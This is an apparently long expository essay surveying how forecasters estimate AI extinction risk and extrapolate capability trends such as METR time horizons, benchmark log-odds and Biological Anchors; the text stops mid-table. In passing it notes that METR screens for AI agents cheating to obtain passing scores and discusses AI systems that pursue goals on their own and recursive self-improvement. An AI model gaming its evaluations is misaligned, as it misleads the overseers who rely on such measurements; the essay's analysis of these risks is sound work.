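Estimates vary enormously both between reference classes and within them. About half of the species of large land animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% risk from a newly intelligent species. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have not driven anything extinct. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6%. Dividing it instead by the number of primate species, about 450, gives 0.1%. All three estimates use the same fossil evidence and differ only in which animals count as "newly intelligent".

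No threatening invention has caused extinction, so the estimated risk depends almost entirely on how many inventions are counted as threatening. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, which gives a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless cases. Seven threatening inventions would give 6.3% and eighty would give 0.6%, close to the two ends of the range in the table. Freitas-Groff decided subjectively which inventions would have seemed threatening beforehand.

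The average across the classes depends heavily on the method. The ordinary weighted average is 3.8%, but the geometric mean is 0.03%, because very low estimates pull it down much more. Freitas-Groff considers anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 a possible starting point. The estimates for how much of humanity's resources AI would control are much higher, between 5% and 60%, so on these figures humans are far more likely to lose some of their power than to die out.

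In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody foresaw where the printing press or fossil fuels would lead when people began using them, yet people were right to go ahead. He concluded that the right attitude to predictions of extinction is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that one can get almost any base rate by choosing the right reference class. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture began, and none killed humanity, so the rate is about 0%. But about a dozen times an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, so the rate is about 100%. People on the LessWrong forum call arguing back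 and forth with competing reference classes "reference class tennis".

Neither rate deserves much trust. Steinhardt points out that extinctions in general include cases where a species gradually evolved into another one, which is hardly a catastrophe. Some of the dozen successions may have happened this way. The inventions in the other class, such as the printing press, do nothing unless someone operates them, so their record is good evidence about AI as a tool but much weaker evidence about AI systems that pursue goals on their own.

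Alexander's argument about what follows from ignorance is stronger. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching, nobody would know what it would do, but it would be strange to conclude that everything will be fine. It would be equally wrong to list a hundred things the aliens might want and give each a 1% chance, because they aren't equally likely or equally specific. Alexander then says that we should give a statement a 50% chance if we are totally uncertain about it. This has a similar problem, since "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't" is also just one way to divide the future. Alexander's own estimate at the time was 33%, and it relied on arguments about AI, not on ignorance.

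Freitas-Groff accepts that people can play "reference class tennis", trading rival comparisons, but thinks this shows which comparison a person needs to reach a given number. Someone who puts the risk at 30% probably has to rely on what humans did to other animals, and can then explain why AI would treat humans similarly. To defend one in a million, a person has to explain why that comparison deserves almost no weight.

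### Earlier alarms about technology

Many people answer warnings about AI by pointing out that earlier warnings came to nothing, sometimes citing only one example. An example chosen because it was a false alarm shows only that false alarms exist. In an essay at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses what he calls the "coffeepocalypse" argument, that AI will be safe because people used to fear coffee and it turned out to be safe. But people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline, which went on to do a great deal of harm.

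Alexander admits he liked an argument with the same flaw. The AI researcher Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. This example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is hardly evidence that superintelligence is possible.

A better version of the argument presents a series of alarms and explains why they recur. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) starts with the years after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. People later feared fallout from cobalt bombs, overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution, nuclear winter, and a planet too hot to live on.

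According to Landau-Taylor, these fears follow a similar pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it became extreme enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that it will happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years without an apocalypse, most people lose interest. Landau-Taylor thinks people who predict AI doom make the same jump from "possible" to "soon".

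Some of these alarms are hard to score as false. The warnings about fallout and nuclear winter described the effects of a nuclear war that has not happened. Landau-Taylor has evidence against nuclear winter, since smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere faster than the models predicted. This is a reason to doubt the physics, but it does not show that a forecast failed. Pollution became less dangerous partly because governments forced companies to clean up. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilization, but the next war killed about 7% of Europe's people and would easily pass Steinhardt's 1% threshold.

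Suppose we nevertheless count all seven as independent false alarms. If each had a 50% chance of coming true, the probability that all seven would fail was under 1%. If each had a 5% chance, it was about 70%. The record should therefore substantially lower the estimate of someone who is nearly certain of doom and expects AI to resemble the other cases, but it should barely change the estimate of someone who puts the risk at 5%.

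If modern societies produce stories of technological doom whatever the facts, as Landau-Taylor's pattern suggests, then the popularity of such a story is almost no evidence for or against the danger (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Readers then have to judge the danger on the technical case. Landau-Taylor agrees that people should judge each prediction on its merits, and considers the case for imminent AI doom incomplete.

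### What a measured rate would require

The false-alarm argument would be strongest if someone had measured how often comparable warnings turned out to be false. If 95 out of 100 had been false, the next one would start with a 5% chance of being true. That would count heavily against a starting estimate of 90%, but a 5% chance of extinction would still be alarming. By the rule of three, getting below 1% this way would take about 300 comparable warnings, all of them false.

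The closest thing to such a measurement concerns health and environmental regulation. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) found 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. Only four met the paper's definition of a false alarm, which required that regulators had acted and that later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later account by Hansen and Tickner, reports that about a third of the 88 were real risks and another third remained unresolved.

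Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count can't support this, because the sample included only cases that someone had called false alarms, and nobody knows how many warnings there were in total. The definition also excludes alarms that regulators ignored, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies have not supported. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the criteria could label even nonexistent risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

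One of the four false alarms came partly from a base rate. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. Health officials knew that a major epidemic had followed every previous new flu strain. That made the base rate 100%, but it can't have been based on more than a handful of strains. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines and 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came.

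To get a fair sample, researchers would have to collect warnings before looking up their outcomes. For example, they could record every warning of mass death published in a chosen set of newspapers and journals between 1900 and 2000, and then check what happened. They would need rules that both sides accept for classifying warnings that came partly true, led to successful precautions, or have not yet reached their deadline. To show that people worry too much in general, they would also have to count the disasters that people failed to worry about. Alexander suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible. Even with such a sample, people could disagree about whether warnings about AI belong in the same category as the others.

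### The case against using extinction probabilities

Some people conclude that governments should ignore numerical estimates of the risk of AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for this risk.

One way to support a forecast is induction from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, though a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the choice of which past cases to use always involves some intuition, and that the amount varies. But they think human extinction from AI is an extreme case. The extinction of animals and the history of industrial accidents, they say, give no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent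 AI or lose control of it.

Forecasters can also deduce a risk from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, although nobody has seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the asteroid calculation. The assumption also doesn't address loss of control.

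That leaves subjective estimates, which vary widely. Kauk (2026) points out in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that AI researchers in one large survey gave answers from 0% to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records can't show who is exaggerating very small risks.

In one thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does too, but never gives a number below 1%, so it would put 1% on a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only 1% of questions, where their expected Brier scores differ by roughly 0.01². The average gap over all questions is therefore about 0.01³, or one in a million. Luck makes a forecaster's average score over N questions vary by about √(0.1/N). On these assumptions, F would need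 on the order of a trillion questions to be reasonably sure of beating G.

This exaggerates the difficulty, because F and G are answering different questions, and one may get luckier questions than the other. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Collecting 1,000 such questions would be hard but not absurd. The bigger obstacle, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at predicting rare coups or floods may not carry over to predicting superhuman AI.

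They want governments to adopt policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because, they argue, a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also think forecasts of nearer and better-defined things, such as AI's economic effects, can be useful.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

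Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that everybody makes forecasts, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that a number just makes the forecast clearer and lets others see when it changes. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on the site put its chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on February 11, 2022, about two weeks before it happened, while some newspaper commentators were still saying it wouldn't happen. The example is a good argument for numbers in general, but those forecasters could follow troop movements week by week and had an answer within months, so their success is weak evidence about extinction forecasts.

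Hickman also imagines two people who disagree about AI. One puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. The other gives 10% and 80%. If the attack happens, Hickman suggests, the first person might raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. The first change is impossible under the rules of probability. Learning that an event with a 1% chance has happened can multiply another probability by at most 100, so the first person could go no higher than one in 10,000. The mistake somewhat supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught it if the two people had said "very unlikely" and "quite possible". But it also shows that people can easily write down numbers that don't fit together.

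Another reply is that unreliability undermines low estimates too, as Aryeh Englander argued in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. Englander asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase it. Englander was happy to support policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if the risk is high.

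Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives a partial answer by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a sensible rule for governments, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is. They also suggest a number themselves. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission described a 15% estimate as optimistic, they remarked that it was about a thousand times too high for that label, which would put an optimist's estimate at around 0.015%. Their criticism is convincing against anyone who presents 10% as if it were a measurement, but it doesn't support a confident estimate of 0.01%.

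### Bounds instead of a single number

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) looks for a way to express ignorance without hiding it in a probability. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. If none of the hidden sides has a star, the chance of rolling one is 1/6. If all three do, it is 4/6. The true chance is somewhere in that range, but the reader can't tell where from the visible sides. One could guess 1/3 by assuming that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, or 5/12 (42%) by assuming that each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank. Both answers are reasonable, and each depends on an assumption about the hidden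 sides.

Lohn recommends reporting the two limits, using terms from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, which is 1/6 for the star. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome, which is 4/6 for the star because two sides are certainly blank. An analyst can write this as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (1/6 for the star), certainty that it won't (2/6), and ignorance (3/6). When there is no ignorance, Belief and Plausibility both equal the probability.

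Experts who give the same probability can mean very different things by it. Lohn starts with three numbers, for evidence that the event will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. He gets a probability by ignoring the ignorance and dividing the evidence for the event by all the evidence. An expert with 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against and no ignorance gives 25%, and an expert with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance also gives 25%. The second expert has almost no evidence either way and considers catastrophe almost entirely plausible.

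Forecasters who give very different probabilities may also agree on the amount of evidence for an outcome. In one study, a group of AI skeptics and a group of people concerned about AI gave probabilities of extinction that differed by a factor of 250. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have had the same small amount of evidence for extinction, 0.0005, and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups about it.

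Combining experts' judgments is harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and their judgments are independent. If both leave the rest as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because both provide evidence for catastrophe and neither provides any against it. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, they partly contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and rescales what is left, which gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

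Lohn concedes that such differences are an important shortcoming and that these methods still attempt to "quantify the unknowable". An analyst has to choose a rule, much as a forecaster has to choose a reference class. The die is also an easier case than AI, since everyone knows it has six sides. A government told that catastrophe has a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997 still has to decide what to do.

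The brief's practical advice doesn't depend on any of these rules. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't. The answers would distinguish an expert who says 25% after weighing a lot of evidence on both sides from one who says 25% because they have little evidence to go on.

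## Extending measured trends

Forecasters can avoid arguments about reference classes by comparing AI only with its own past. They measure how capable AI systems were at different dates, draw a curve through the results and extend it. This method, called extrapolation, has done better than individual forecasters on some AI questions.

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster chooses what to measure, which scale to plot it on, which curve to fit to which years, and how far to extend it. A different choice at any of these steps can change the forecast by years. The forecaster should also say how large the error could be.

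The most widely used AI trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises how people read the graph.

### How METR measures a time horizon

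METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours (the square root of 2 × 8). METR has no reliable human times for some tasks and uses expert estimates instead.

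AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR looks for runs in which an agent got a passing score by cheating. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon and β is 0.7 (invented numbers). It would succeed on about 33% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours. Its 99% horizon would be only about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them.

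The time horizon refers to an amount of human labor, as one of the measure's main authors explained in a January 2026 note for METR (2026). People often take it for the length of time an AI system can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the humans used for comparison are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

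A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to a working month

METR first estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height, so exponential growth looks like a straight line. METR also tried a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a particular date, but the exponential fitted the data much better.

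Suppose the best model has a one-hour horizon. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take 7.4 doublings, because 2 to the power of 7.4 is about 167. That would take 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 30 months if it doubles every four.

METR has published several doubling times for AI time horizons. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the pace may have risen to a doubling every four months in 2024. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, and the new estimate for the whole period was 196 days. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The latest doubling time is about 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

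| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 1 hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 52 months |
| Whole period, revised tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times | 48 months |
| Faster pace from 2024 | 4 months | 8 times | 30 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | 27 months |

Revising the tasks changed the forecast by four months, but fitting the trend to recent years instead of the whole period changed it by about two years.

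The forecast also depends on where models are today. Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or 40 hours. Reaching tasks that take a working month requires about two more doublings, which would take 7 months at the latest pace and 14 at the old one. Models would reach tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours, in 20 months at the latest pace and 40 at the old one.

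### Would the faster pace last?

In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would continue or fall back to the long-run trend, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Cotra also compromised in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 in case the faster trend was real, and gave a 20% chance of more than 40. Such compromises are reasonable when both trends are plausible, but they will probably be off whichever trend holds.

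Weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) concluded that the January forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the five-hour model, so its expected horizon was about 6.4 hours if horizons doubled every seven months and about 7.7 hours if they doubled every four. Both figures are inside the interval, so the measurement alone was poor evidence about which trend was right, though it was some evidence that both were too slow.

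The two trends differ much more over a year. From five hours in late 2025, the slower one reaches about 16 hours a year later and the faster one reaches 40. METR's November figure of about a work week clearly fits the faster trend better, although the comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks between the two measurements.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, gives a reason to expect a slowdown anyway. It attributes part of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program rewards it for correct answers. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computing power, but they can't once it makes up a sizable share, because a large expense is much harder to multiply by ten than a small one. The post put growth at about 10 times a year and predicted that it would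 slow in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling in METR's November update is also about 10 times a year, so it shows no slowdown yet, though the explanation could still be right about 2027.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which doesn't rely on human completion times, also shows no return to the slower pace. The index combines many benchmarks by assuming that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, then estimating both from the scores. This lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its November 11 newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

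The ECI isn't precise enough to reveal a small change of pace quickly. The same newsletter gave GPT-6 Astra 169 points, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166. The scores presumably differ because Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new results come in. The three-point gap is equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. A single number also hides differences between subjects. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering.

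The trend could also speed up again if AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's main result (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems). Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the increase. If so, even a curve fitted to the years since 2024 may be too slow. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

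### Reading scores on a log-odds scale

Time horizons can keep doubling, but a benchmark score can't go above 100%. A straight line through percentages will therefore go wrong sooner or later. It is usually better to convert a score p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, while going from 10% to 12%, also a gain of two percentage points, is a step of only 0.20. Going from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81. Todd missed this in some early forecasts, which is one reason they were too slow.

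Suppose the log-odds of a model's score rise by 0.8 every six months, starting from a score of 2%. The scores are then 2%, 4%, 9%, 18%, 33%, 53%, 71%, 85% and 92%. Although the log-odds rise at a constant rate, someone who looks only at the percentages might dismiss AI in the first year, announce a sudden breakthrough in the second and third, and say that progress has stalled in the fourth.

Using log-odds also changes how one judges past forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, people forecast that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 88% during 2025. On Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, they expected a rise from 35% to 62%. The expected rises were 16 and 27 percentage points, but nearly equal in log-odds, at 1.06 and 1.11. The actual scores were 81% and 82%, which are rises of 0.51 and 2.14 in log-odds. Progress was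 therefore about half what the forecasters expected on SWE-Bench Verified and nearly twice what they expected on Cybench.

Log-odds become misleading near the top of a benchmark's range if some of the questions are faulty. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the error rate in SWE-Bench Verified between 5% and 10%. If 10% of the problems are impossible, a model that scores 81% has solved 90% of the solvable ones. Its log-odds should be 2.20 instead of 1.45, and it can gain at most 9 more percentage points.

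A more basic objection is that equal steps in log-odds may not be equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI works like a temperature scale, on which each extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't measure how much better. If a benchmark consisted of major scientific discoveries, for example, going from 0% to 1% would matter far more than going from 50% to 60%.

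Time horizons have the same problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

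That easy stretch could explain part of the speed-up in 2024, since leading models crossed much of it in 2023 and 2024, but it probably isn't the main explanation. Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily again beyond 30 minutes, and horizons have kept doubling at the faster pace up to about a work week.

### How errors grow with distance

Even large errors in the time horizons don't change the forecast dates much. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong post, varied how METR handles human times. METR ignores failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by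 about eight months at the slower pace.

The doubling time could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to better people. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easier ones, and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

A wrong growth rate does more damage than a wrong starting point, because its effect increases with every year of the forecast. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how quickly in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using the historical costs of 53 technologies. They took each technology's past data, pretended not to know what came next, made forecasts and recorded the errors. Costs tended to fall exponentially, but with random shocks that later years did not undo. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is

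K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a year's shock, on a logarithmic scale, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the growth rate. The first term under the root comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from not knowing the true growth rate, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back.

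METR's original record covers about six years. Suppose that growth in a typical year is about one doubling above or below average. This figure is invented, but it is not extreme for a trend that has gone from 1.7 doublings a year to 3.3. The typical error would then be about 1.6 doublings after two years, 3 after five and 5.2 after ten, which means the predicted time horizon would be off by a factor of 3, 8 and 36 respectively. About a third of the time, the error would be larger. A two-year extrapolation of METR's trend is therefore useful, but a ten-year one deserves very little confidence.

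These figures may still be too optimistic for AI. Farmer and Lafond studied the costs of technologies such as solar panels, for which the unit of measurement is not in dispute. Their model also assumes that the average growth rate stays the same, so it can't predict that a new training method will change the rate or that the trend will end.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Exponential growth can't continue forever, so some researchers fit S-curves, which start out like exponentials and then level off. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modeled the history of AI as the sum of several S-curves, one for each wave of technology, each with its own ceiling, midpoint and speed. They fitted the model to the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and checked it on the number of AI papers. They estimated that the current wave was growing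 fastest around 2024 and would decline around 2035 to 2040 unless someone made a fundamental breakthrough.

The idea of successive waves fits the history of AI, which has had two earlier booms followed by slumps. But a count of famous systems is a weak measure of how capable they are. The number of new systems could level off while their capabilities improve at an increasing rate. The estimated peak also falls just after the data end, where an S-curve is hardest to estimate.

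It is hard to estimate an S-curve's ceiling from data collected before growth slows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two S-curves start at one hour and grow at the same initial rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After the time an exponential would need for four doublings, they are at 13.9 and 15.8 hours, which METR's measurements could not distinguish. After ten doublings, the exponential is at 1,024 hours and the S-curves are at 91 and 506. METR gives this as a reason not to fit an S-curve to its own data. Growth in time horizons shows no sign of slowing, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimated ceilings.

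METR's argument is sound, but if the data can't show where the ceiling is, they also can't show that it is far away. An exponential is a sensible default for the next couple of years because it doesn't require a guess about the ceiling. A forecaster who claims that growth will stop at a particular point, or continue for another 20 years, needs evidence from outside the curve, such as limits on chips, electricity or data.

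The condition in Jin and colleagues' forecast also makes the forecast hard to test. If AI is still improving quickly in 2040, one could say that a fundamental breakthrough must have happened. Jin and colleagues would need to say in advance what counts as a fundamental breakthrough.

### When the measure is not the outcome

The most important objection to extrapolation is that even if the curve is right, it doesn't measure what people care about. People mainly want to know when AI will be able to do a month of someone's job, rather than when it will finish a 167-hour programming task for METR.

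Leading benchmarks often become too easy to be informative within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. The November update was partly a response to this. But each new set of tasks makes the trend harder to follow, because a bend in the curve may come from the tasks rather than the models.

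Benchmark scores can also rise because test questions leak into training data, which Sarma and colleagues note has happened repeatedly. Even without leaks, a developer can focus training on the skills that a well-known test measures. Epoch AI mentions that Anthropic often lists SWE-Bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Those scores may therefore rise faster than general programming ability.

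The biggest worry is probably that the benchmarks leave out features of real jobs, such as other people, unclear goals and results that take months to judge. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks like METR's standard ones, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the whole work instead of running automatic tests.

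Some of the new tasks in November's update required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its employees considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard for employees, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on the ECI.

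In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure in hours the gap between benchmark results and real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models handle real work inside the companies. Naam used ECI scores to estimate METR's 80% horizon for the same models, and the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model available on September 1 had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

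These ratios are uncertain. Naam converted the METR horizons for these models from another index instead of using measured ones. Real work may also include some tasks that nobody could complete, which would make the internal horizons too short. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published much less data, is far ahead. Still, only very large errors could reduce a ratio of 33 to one, so people shouldn't read METR's horizons as the length of real jobs that AI can do.

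Defenders of extrapolation can accept all this and reply that the gap only causes a delay if it stays the same size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work would be a year and a half behind the benchmark, and at seven months it would be about three years behind. Someone who expected the benchmark to reach a working month in 2027 could expect AI to do a month of real work between late 2028 and 2030. METR's findings on other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer, support this reply. It found similar exponential trends, although the horizons differed greatly and much of the data was weaker.

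Naam's more serious claim is that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend or AI 2027 (a scenario of very rapid progress) predicts. If that continues, the delay between benchmarks and real work isn't fixed, and the benchmark trend can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do real work. But this is only four months of data from one company. Employees may also give a model harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

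Companies or independent testers could settle this by keeping a fixed sample of real tasks, having people grade the results without knowing which model produced them, and repeating the test every few months alongside METR's. If the horizon for real work grows as fast as METR's, OpenAI's 12 minutes should become about two hours within a year, but if it doubles only once a year, it will be 24 minutes.

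## Models and scenarios built from assumptions

Forecasters can extend a trend without knowing why it rises. A model adds a claim about causes, for example that AI improves because companies train it with more computing power, and that it will match people once the training is large enough. If the claim is right, forecasters can work out what would happen if spending slowed or AI systems began to do AI research, which they can't do with a curve fitted to past scores. But the model needs a number for each cause, and forecasters have to guess the numbers that nobody has measured.

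Suppose a forecast multiplies four such numbers, each typically off by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of nine (3 to the power of √4). If all four errors are in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 81. Something similar happened to the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s.

### The Biological Anchors report

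In her 2020 draft report Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, she split this into two questions: how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, and when an AI project could pay for it.

Cotra answered the first question by comparison with the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible. The computation that "trained" the brain could mean one person's brain activity up to adulthood, or the activity of every nervous system in evolutionary history. Cotra therefore used six comparisons, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The estimates are in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

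| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like model, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
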